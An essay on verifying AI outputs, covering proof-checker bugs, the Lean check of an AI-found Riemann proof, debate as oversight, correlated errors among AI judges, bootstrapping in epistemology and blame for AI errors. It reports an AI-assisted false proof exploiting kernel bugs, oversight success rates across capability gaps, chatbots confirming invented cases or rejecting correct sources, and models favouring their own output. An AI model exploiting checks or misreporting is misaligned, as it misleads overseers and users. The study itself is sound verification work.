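A proof checker is software, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written by another programmer in another language. De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof was invalid and exploited a different bug in each program. The kernel failed to inspect one part of an unusual kind of definition. Nanoda inspected that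 part, but the old version wrongly accepted the expression it found there. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of getting a clear report, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed.

Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, responds to the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* by doubting the value of independent checkers. He knew of no instance in which one had detected an error that got past a kernel, and he compares relying on one to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. Two days later de Moura could partly answer him. An AI system specialised in cybersecurity had helped de Moura's team find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But these were bugs that people went looking for, not false proofs that someone had already put forward.

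A second checker adds more when it fails in different cases from the first. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Nanoda's bug was unrelated, so a false proof had to exploit both bugs at once to pass both the kernel and Nanoda. That is harder, but the Collatz case showed it is possible.

Lean's developers responded by proving that a checker works. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote the checker, con-leche, under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, along with a proof that whatever it accepts holds in a model built from ordinary set theory. If set theory is consistent, con-leche cannot accept a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the guarantee depends on the kernel having been right about it. A fault in the compiler that makes con-leche a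 running program could also undermine the guarantee. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. To undermine the guarantee, a compiler fault would now have to affect both languages in the same way.

Breitner thinks the fear that AI systems will secretly exploit such bugs is still theoretical. He has not seen one try unless somebody asked it to.

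### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2. The function's zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out.

No human could have checked the proof by reading it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released only Lean code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. They went through four questions that Buzzard had published the week before:

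1. Does the formal statement say what it should? The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this one.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
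3. Does it prove that statement? A library of this size could redefine a term somewhere, so that the final line reads correctly but means something easier. Volunteers wrote out the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug? Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it.

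*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes one set of checks at MIT. The theorem depends only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda took about 28 minutes to accept the proof on a large computer, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they could not handle one of its definitions, and lean4lean ran out of steps on five files, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports similar checks at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein also checked a version of about 76,000 lines that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted on 25 November, and all six checkers he ran accepted it.

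Goldman's evidence would have left outsiders in doubt on the first day, because Alpöge's employer had an obvious interest in the result and nobody else had understood the argument. The checks made both facts much less important, because people with no stake in Anthropic could run them. Sutherland and Rubinstein did use an Anthropic program, Claude Code, for their checks, but they published the logs and the means of repeating the checks, so a false report from either would have been easy to expose.

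Someone who reads about the proof in a newspaper still relies on testimony. She probably can't read Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and she doesn't have the 50 gigabytes of memory the fastest check requires. But she no longer has to trust Alpöge or Claude, only that at least one of the dozens of people who could have exposed a failure, and would have become famous for it, would have noticed and spoken up.

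The checks show that the hypothesis is true but not why, so mathematicians, like biologists with an AlphaFold prediction, know something they do not yet understand. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to 13 further claims in classical language but proves none of them outright.

On the same day, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written entirely without AI, that was meant to prove a more general form of the hypothesis. Brian Conrad, an expert whose judgement Vakil trusts, had studied it for months and thought it looked good so far. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. By Goldman's criteria, the draft had excellent support, since Conrad had a strong record and no evident interest in the result. But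 his months of study had missed problems that people using AI found within hours of the posting.

### Papers that come with proof code

Readers can easily overlook that proof code supports only what it proves. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours. The cause was a sign error, a kind of mistake that a proof-checking kernel never accepts. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Buzzard notes that the three withdrawn ones did not.

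Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had yet checked many of the papers against all four questions, although he saw no reason to expect the papers to fail.

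A written argument may be wrong even when the Lean code produced from it proves the main theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model produced a valid proof with the right factors, so anyone who saw only that the code compiled would have thought the original argument was sound.

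Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. At one point the paper states a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The difference matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the code supports belief in the theorem but leaves the paper's own reasoning unchecked, so the paper needs ordinary peer review, though they do not claim that it is wrong.

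Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program could faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because resolving ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result applies to translating all possible texts, so an author and a Lean expert can still agree on what one particular theorem means, as Loeffler and Stoll's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows.

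### Debate in front of a weaker judge

Most questions, including whether the couple can take down their wall, have no formal statement for a kernel to check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for such questions, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. The judge would need to understand only the point that decided the debate, not the whole subject. A single persuasive system can mislead a listener, but in a debate an equally skilled opponent has a reason to expose the deception.

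Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024. Two copies of a language model argued about questions on a story that the judge was not allowed to read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges chose it 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But the judges could easily check quotations, because software marked every one that really appeared in the story. They could also have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it, whereas the couple could read every plan of their house and still not know what holds up the floor.

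In later work, debate helped less when the judge lacked skill rather than information. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in 2024. Judges did better with two debaters than with a single AI adviser that might be arguing for a wrong answer. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as in mathematics questions, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

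In 2025 Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10% compared with a single adviser, and it helped people who already held mainstream views more than it helped sceptics. The same year, Engels and colleagues estimated how well oversight would work as the gap in ability between overseer and system grew. They rated systems on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should score about 91%. Even with a chain of overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger system, they estimated the chance of success across a 400-point gap at 51.7% for debate and 10% for finding a flaw deliberately hidden in computer code.

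Debate also has a weakness that a judge can't fix by paying closer attention. In experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest debater can give a long argument with an error somewhere in it. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to find the faulty step, so the judge sees a detailed argument on one side and only a denial on the other. A proof checker avoids this problem because it checks all 17 million lines.

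### Grading by hand

When answers can't be checked easily, someone who can do the work has to examine them. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. Its staff graded the output by hand against the standard Epoch expects of employees, and no model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

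Most benchmark questions have answers that a program can mark. Epoch's graders found faults that such a program would miss. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. The index gave users no reason to prefer either model, even though one was much better at this kind of work. The index is a track record in Goldman's sense, but it covers the questions that are easy to mark.

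Hand grading takes hours of skilled work, so Epoch could cover only a few tasks, and another organisation's staff might have weighed the faults differently. It also works only while the graders are at least as good as the models. If a model produced better research than Epoch's staff could, they might mark it down for differing from what they would have done. Using a model to grade would not have solved this, because Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

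## Using AI to vouch for AI

Few people have time to grade an AI system's answers by hand, so many users ask the chatbot itself whether an answer is right, and developers often have one model grade another. Philosophers have studied the problem with this for more than two decades, mostly using the example of a fuel gauge.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver called Roxanne. Her fuel gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no evidence about it either way. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out how she reasons:

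1. She sees that the gauge reads "full".
2. She believes the gauge, so she believes that the tank is full.
3. She puts these two beliefs together and concludes that the gauge was right this time.
4. She does the same on many other days, with various readings, and concludes each time that the gauge was right.
5. She infers from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable.

This is called bootstrapping, which means concluding that a source is reliable from a track record that only the source confirms. It seems worthless because Roxanne's record would look just as perfect if the needle moved at random. She compares each reading only with itself, so a year of readings gives her less evidence about the fuel gauge's reliability than checking the tank once with a dipstick would.

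But every step appears to be justified under reliabilism. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full. Step 3 follows logically from those beliefs, and step 5 is ordinary induction. Vogel took this as a reason to reject reliabilism. A reliabilist might blame the induction, but Titelbaum points out that bootstrapping can work without it. If Roxanne somehow knew that her gauge was either reliable or never right, she could deduce from a single reading that it was reliable.

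Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that many other theories have the same problem, which he calls the problem of easy knowledge. Melchior explains in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* that it affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know the source is reliable. Anti-reductionism about testimony is such a theory. If a traveller may believe a stranger's directions by default, she could apparently ask him ten questions, believe all ten answers and conclude that he is an excellent guide. In another of Cohen's examples, someone sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and deduces that it is not a white table under a red light. The deduction is valid, but she has done nothing to rule out the red light.

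One solution is to require that a person already know a source is reliable before she can gain knowledge from it. Roxanne would then never get past step 2. But this principle threatens to rule out all knowledge. To learn the temperature from a thermometer, a person would first have to know that the thermometer was reliable. She might check it against a second thermometer, but then she would need a third to check the second. Checking two thermometers against each other would not be enough, because both could be wrong in the same way.

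Melchior concludes that people have three unattractive options. They can accept easy knowledge, accept scepticism, or deny closure, the principle that someone who knows one thing and knows that a second thing follows from it also knows the second. Without closure, Roxanne could know that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, yet not know that the gauge is right.

### What is wrong with bootstrapping

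According to Titelbaum, the problem is that Roxanne's procedure could never have counted against the gauge. He calls this a "no-lose investigation" and defines it by three conditions. Beforehand, the investigator is not justified in believing the claim. She knows that the investigation will not justify her in believing that the claim is false, and that it will justify her in believing the claim if it is true.

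Titelbaum gives the example of a king who wants to know whether the jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. Giacomo is a ladies' man and all his stories are true, but the king has learned nothing, because he would have heard such stories either way. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification would let the king gain a justified belief this way. A theory can avoid this result by denying closure, by holding that people are entitled to trust some basic sources, such as perception, without earning that trust, or by holding that people can always tell when they lack justification. Few reliabilists would accept the last option, since a broken gauge looks the same to Roxanne as a working one.

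Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, finds the mistake earlier, at step 2. He argues that there is nothing especially bad about using a source to assess itself. Roxanne goes wrong because she believes a source that she has no reason to think reliable, which would be a mistake on any subject. He also works out how confident she should be. If she thinks it equally likely that the gauge is always right and that it is right half the time, her confidence in each reading should be:

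0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

If she stays at 0.75, more readings never improve her opinion of the gauge. She can bootstrap only by being more confident in the readings than her evidence allows.

Barnett's diagnosis is more useful than Titelbaum's because it gives Roxanne a level of confidence to adopt, but it comes close to the principle that leads to scepticism. Barnett thinks the most promising way out is to require evidence of reliability for outside sources but not for a person's own faculties. Sosa separates instruments from the senses in the same way. Melchior objects that it is hard to find an argument for treating the two differently.

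Some philosophers defend bootstrapping in certain cases. According to Melchior, Michael Bergmann thinks it is harmless when the person neither has nor should have serious doubts about the source. Peter Markie holds that bootstrapping gives Roxanne some evidence, although she could not use that evidence to answer anyone who doubted the gauge. Cohen replies that the reasoning should not convince Roxanne herself either. Even if Bergmann is right, his defence does not cover someone who asks a chatbot whether its last answer was true, since she is already questioning the source.

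### Asking a chatbot to confirm itself

Asking a source whether it is reliable differs from what Roxanne does, because the source could answer no. Barnett calls this self-verification and shows that it can provide some evidence. He imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. Carol asks an islander, who is equally likely to be either, whether he is a knight. A knight would always say yes and a fool would half the time, so a yes should raise her confidence that he is a knight from 1/2 to 2/3.

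If he had told her instead that another islander was a knight, and she had started at 1/2 about that person too, her confidence in that person being a knight should have risen to 3/4. His word about himself is weaker evidence because a fool who answers wrongly about himself always claims to be a knight. How much she learns from his answer also depends on which other possibilities she considers. Suppose the man is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave (someone who always answers incorrectly). A knave would also claim to be a knight, so after a yes she should still expect his next answer to be right only half the time.

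The value of a chatbot's confirmation similarly depends on how much more often it confirms true answers than false ones. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers for citing invented cases in Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's suit against an airline. When one of them, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT about the cases, it replied that they were real and that he could find them in legal databases. Suppose a chatbot confirms 98% of real cases and 95% of invented ones. A lawyer who thought a case equally likely to be real or invented should be only about 51% confident that it is real after the chatbot confirms it. Searching one of those databases would have been a much better check, because an invented case would not have been there.

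A chatbot can also reject a correct outside check. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 in January 2026 why the Venezuelan politician María Corina Machado had won the prize. It replied that she had not, and that he was probably thinking of the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize, which she had received in 2024. Earp pasted in a passage from that week's *New York Times* that mentioned her Nobel. ChatGPT called the passage "factually wrong", suggested that the newspaper had confused the two prizes, and recommended a correction. Earp began to wonder whether the newspaper and his own memory were both wrong.

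Machado won the prize in October 2025, and Earp thinks the recency of the news is essential to the explanation. If the model's training text ended before then and ChatGPT did not search the web, it would have denied that she had won whether or not she had. In that case, neither the denial nor the detailed account of the supposed mix-up gave him any reason to doubt the newspaper, though the account included a fact about the Sakharov Prize and probably made the denial more convincing.

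Repeating a question in a new conversation is somewhat better than Roxanne's test of asking the chatbot whether it is sure, because only repetition can count against an answer. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday, anyone could see that at least two were wrong. But three matching answers would add little support, just as the agreement of a guru's followers adds little to what the guru says.

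### A second model as checker

Asking a different model could avoid this problem if it makes different errors. Suppose 800 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are true, and a second model checks all 1,000. It approves 720 of the true answers (90%) and 60 of the 200 false ones (30%). An approved answer has a 92% chance of being true, compared with 80% before the check.

The value of adding a second checker depends on how many of those 60 false answers it rejects. The table shows how many answers pass both checks.

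| Additional checker | True answers approved | False answers approved | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 60 | 92.3% |
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 648 | 18 | 97.3% |
| Equally accurate, partly shared errors | 648 | 42 | 93.9% |
| Equally accurate, same verdict every time | 720 | 60 | 92.3% |
| Less accurate, independent errors | 504 | 24 | 95.5% |

The less accurate checker approves 70% of true answers and 40% of false ones. Even so, adding it as the second checker makes passing both checks better evidence that an answer is true than adding a more accurate checker that shares many of the first one's errors. However, it rejects 216 true answers that the first checker approved.

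An independent check is one that does not tend to fail in the same cases as the thing it checks. A model from a different company is not necessarily independent, because both models may have learned from the same web pages, or one may have learned from the other's outputs. A database search or a computer-checked proof is more likely to be independent, since it does not fail merely because a false answer sounds plausible.

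### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

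Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Some judges also greatly inflated the scores of other models from their own company. This resembles self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. Epoch AI also saw self-preference when it compared models' work with people's.

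Judges that compare two responses, without a fixed key, also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were 91% to 93% accurate on a standard benchmark. The three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with this formula:

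effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges ρ was 0.56, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. Mistakes in the benchmark's labels could explain part of the stronger correlation, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label.

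Even a unanimous panel of AI models can be wrong fairly often. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right about 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. However, the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and on some items the people were divided.

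The effective number does not measure a panel's accuracy. Kohli found that the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 judges outperformed every individual judge, even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading models, the effective number doubled to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone reached 93.3%.

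Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran the largest of these tests, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. They warn that the usual measure, the percentage of verdicts that match people's, ignores matches that would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's verdicts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. The gap between the two measures was 34 to 41 points for all 21 AI judges.

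Chance alone does not seem to explain such a large gap. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about a third, and at that rate, 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of 0.77. The percentage leaves out comparisons that people scored as ties, while the kappa presumably includes them. The results still show that a judge's quality depends heavily on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but at least 14 places lower on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify correct answers.

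Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can be consistent without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time it repeated the test. But when shown each pair of responses in both orders, it chose one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each half the time. A developer who only repeated the test would have made Roxanne's mistake of treating the judge's agreement with itself as evidence of reliability.

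Models of a different design can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Three ordinary language models judged the same items on which Jev had given its 84 most confident wrong verdicts on rating scales. They repeated Jev's error in 96.0% of their verdicts, where independent errors would have produced 50.3%. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

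Many of these cases may have been disputable, since human raters had disagreed about most of Jev's confident errors on items that several people had rated. The models may also have lacked instructions that the raters had received, so a person given the same text might have made the same errors. In practice, though, the language models helped little to correct Jev. When Jev judged the cases where its confidence was high and a language model of the same price class judged the rest, the combination improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

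### Whether AI judging is circular

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, object more fundamentally that using language models to judge language models is "circular by construction". They imagine an AI agent that consults a "risk expert" tool, which is another language model. The tool replies that a task is high-risk, and the software records the reply as it would a sensor reading. The agent now treats a guess as an established fact, although nobody has observed anything new. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering.

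They present a theorem that such circularity is inevitable under three assumptions:

- The system treats the agent's outputs and its tools' outputs as interchangeable.
- It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation.
- It lets outputs from language models affect how firmly it asserts a claim.

They argue that neither better models nor calibration can fix this. Instead, they want software to distinguish between tools that generate claims and tools that observe the world or compute from observations.

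This is a good criticism of careless software. A user who sees "validated" next to a claim should be able to find out whether a database or a language model validated it. But Romanchuk and Bondar accept that their three assumptions are not logically necessary, and a system that labelled another model's verdict as an opinion would not satisfy the second assumption.

They also infer that the check is circular because both outputs are of the same kind, which is not enough. When one historian confirms another's date for a battle, both have made claims, but the check isn't circular if they worked from different records. Roxanne's procedure is circular because she tests the gauge against itself. Checking one model with another comes close to this only when whatever caused the first model's error also leads the second to approve it. The evidence suggests that this happens often, but not always.

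Calibration provides the outside standard that Roxanne lacks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the method. People mark a sample of answers, the judge marks the same sample, and researchers count how often it approves the correct and the incorrect ones. Suppose they get the 90% and 30% of the earlier example, and the judge then approves 78% of a new batch. The share of that batch that is true is:

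(0.78 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.80

Romanchuk and Bondar hold that a claim's standing depends on whether validated rules connect it to observations. An AI judge calibrated against human marks seems to have such a connection. Romanchuk and Bondar would reject this connection because it is statistical, and they count only rules such as mathematical derivations and verified algorithms as validated. But the same standard would prevent doctors from relying on a blood test's measured error rates.

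But calibration has limits. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates become unstable when the judge is poor at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. If a judge approved 62% of correct answers and 58% of incorrect ones, an error of one percentage point in its overall approval rate would shift the corrected estimate by 25 points. Rates measured on one model's answers may also be wrong for another's, because a judge is more likely to approve false answers that it would also have given. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge separately.

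All this takes a lot of human marking. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no correction can more than halve the number of human-marked answers needed. Hossain and colleagues are more hopeful that a small trusted sample can reveal which errors a panel shares. Either way, people have to be able to mark the sample correctly. A judge calibrated on questions people can answer may have different error rates on questions they can't, which is where developers and users most need an AI judge.

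## Responsibility and blame when an AI output misleads

No check catches every error, so some people will act on a false answer. Suppose a court orders a tenant to leave her flat, and she asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal. It replies that she has 30 days, but the limit is 10, so the court rejects her appeal when she files it on the twentieth day. She may have been at fault for believing the reply. The company that built the chatbot, or a company that offered it on its website, may have been at fault for letting it mislead her. Some people would also blame the chatbot. Whether each is at fault is a separate question, since the tenant and the company may both be at fault, or neither may be.

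### Blaming someone for a belief

Epistemic blame is criticism of a person for how she formed, kept or spread a belief. *Epistemic Blame*, a survey by Cameron Boult, gives the example of Max, who reads unreliable tabloids to learn about Prince Harry's love life. His colleague Susan can blame him for this even though he has done nothing immoral. Blaming him involves more than judging that his belief is unjustified, since she could make that judgment and not care. If she blames him, his failing matters to her in some way. Some philosophers doubt that epistemic blame exists, partly because people seem to have little voluntary control over what they believe.

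*What is epistemic blame?* (Brown 2018) describes that engagement as a belief that someone has culpably believed badly and a wish that she had not, which together dispose the blamer to reproach her, get upset or ask for her reasons. Resentment and demands for an apology are often out of place. Brown's example is Maud, who is reliably clairvoyant, as Norman is, but also has strong evidence against her belief. Her clairvoyance makes her sure that the President is in New York, while the television shows apparently live pictures of him in Washington. She understands how strong this evidence is and dismisses it, so her friends can fairly reproach her.

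The tenant would be like Maud if the court's letter were on her kitchen table with the 10-day limit printed in bold, and she believed the chatbot because 30 days suited her better. But it would be unfair to blame her for her false belief if the letter gave no limit, the chatbot's link took her to a court page that still showed the old 30-day limit, and a neighbour who had appealed two years earlier also remembered having 30 days.

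Some externalists hold that a false belief is never justified. They can still call this careful tenant blameless. *Epistemic Blame* notes that they say the same of the victim of a careful deception.

How much checking a user must do to escape blame depends partly on her abilities. Brown compares two people who fall for the same attractive but fallacious argument. One can spot the fallacy and has learned to avoid it, while the other has neither advantage. Brown thinks it would be unfair to be angry with the second person, even if anger would improve his reasoning. By the same standard, a user who has never heard that chatbots make things up deserves less blame for an unchecked belief than a programmer who builds chatbots.

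### Professionals who pass an error on

Suppose the tenant asked an adviser at a housing charity instead, and the adviser got the 30 days from a chatbot and repeated it. She seems more at fault than the tenant would have been, although they relied on the same reply. Sanford Goldberg's *Should have known* helps explain why. He argues that a person should have known something when three conditions hold:

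1. Someone else legitimately expects something of what she knows or how she finds things out.
2. She can meet that expectation only if she knows the fact in question.
3. She does not know it.

Such expectations often come from a person's role. The charity's clients can expect its advisers to know the deadline for an appeal, but nobody can expect this of a tenant who has never been to court. Simion (2024), in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, illustrates Goldberg's view with a doctor who has not kept up with the evidence that bacteria cause stomach ulcers and still believes that stress does. On this view his belief is unjustified, however well it fits the evidence he has.

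Goldberg does not infer that everyone who should have known something is to blame for not knowing it. For example, the charity might have given its adviser an outdated handbook and ten minutes per client. He also notes that it is tempting to apply the idea to organisations. Even if no refuse worker happened to see that the bins were full, perhaps the sanitation department should have known. Likewise, a company may be at fault for what its chatbot tells customers even if no employee has read the conversations.

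Simion objects that social expectations can be bad. If nobody expected people to take reports of sexual assault seriously, Goldberg's view would seem to let people ignore such reports, which cannot be right. The objection matters for AI because expectations about checking are changing. If everyone stopped expecting advisers to check what chatbots tell them, an adviser who didn't check would still meet everyone's expectations, but her clients would miss just as many deadlines. Expectations probably explain why the adviser must know more than the tenant, but how much checking is enough must also depend on how often the chatbot is wrong.

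An adviser can't defend herself by blaming the machine. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, calls "The computer told me to" a "terrible defense". Potarazu and Knoop (2026), in *The 'Littman Test'*, turn his remark into a test of whether the person responsible for a decision can explain it, defend the reasoning behind it and accept responsibility for the outcome. The test is too strict if it requires her to defend the machine's reasoning. A biologist who relies on AlphaFold can cite its track record even though she can't reconstruct how it reached a prediction. The adviser had no comparable record for the deadline, which she could have looked up in a minute.

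Courts hold lawyers to a similar standard. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis, so she is responsible for an invented citation wherever it came from. Penalties have become heavier since the fine in Mata v. Avianca in 2023. In Johnson v. Dunn, in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar over invented citations that one of them had taken from ChatGPT. The other two had not used the chatbot, but their names were on the filings and they had not checked the citations. The judge thought fines were not deterring lawyers enough.

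In June 2025 the High Court in England warned that lawyers who cite invented cases risk contempt proceedings. It also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, treating the problem as partly an organisational failing. By November 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 500 decisions worldwide about invented material. Many involved people representing themselves, from whom a court can expect less.

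### The responsibility gap

A chatbot is a poor target for blame. If it has no beliefs, it can't have believed badly, and most writers on the testimony gap deny that machines can be responsible for their outputs. People reproach chatbots, and developers retrain them after errors, but neither practice shows that a chatbot is at fault. Brown points out that giving someone drugs or brain surgery to improve her behaviour is not a way of blaming her. Retraining seems similar, because it makes the error less likely without holding anyone to account.

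If nobody else is responsible either, there is a responsibility gap. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn create one. He holds that responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary device, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. A machine that changes its own rules as it runs may do things that neither its maker nor its user could predict. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible.

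One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Suppose it tells a healthy woman that she has cancer. Matthias holds that the programmer is not responsible, because he did the best he could and the program's limits were known. An expert can't confirm each diagnosis, because the program is meant for places without one.

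This example both supports and weakens Matthias's argument. The programmer could not have predicted the woman's diagnosis, but he could have predicted roughly how many healthy people in a thousand would get one like it, and someone chose to accept that number. Matthias himself allows that the maker of a self-adjusting lift may be responsible for selling it without warning of its dangers. Similarly, a chatbot's developer can't foresee that a particular tenant will read "30 days", but it can measure how often its model gets legal deadlines wrong and decide whether to release the model. The model's parameters also usually stay fixed while people use it, unlike the rules of Matthias's machines.

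Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there are too many responsible people, not too few. He adapts a case from Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and drove on. Kiener thinks the child's parents have a right to an answer from him, even if he can only tell them that he did his best. He proposes that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, whether or not she was at fault. With a self-driving lorry, this may include the engineers who wrote its software, its testers, the officials who checked that it met the standards, the designers who decided how often it would alert its user, and the user.

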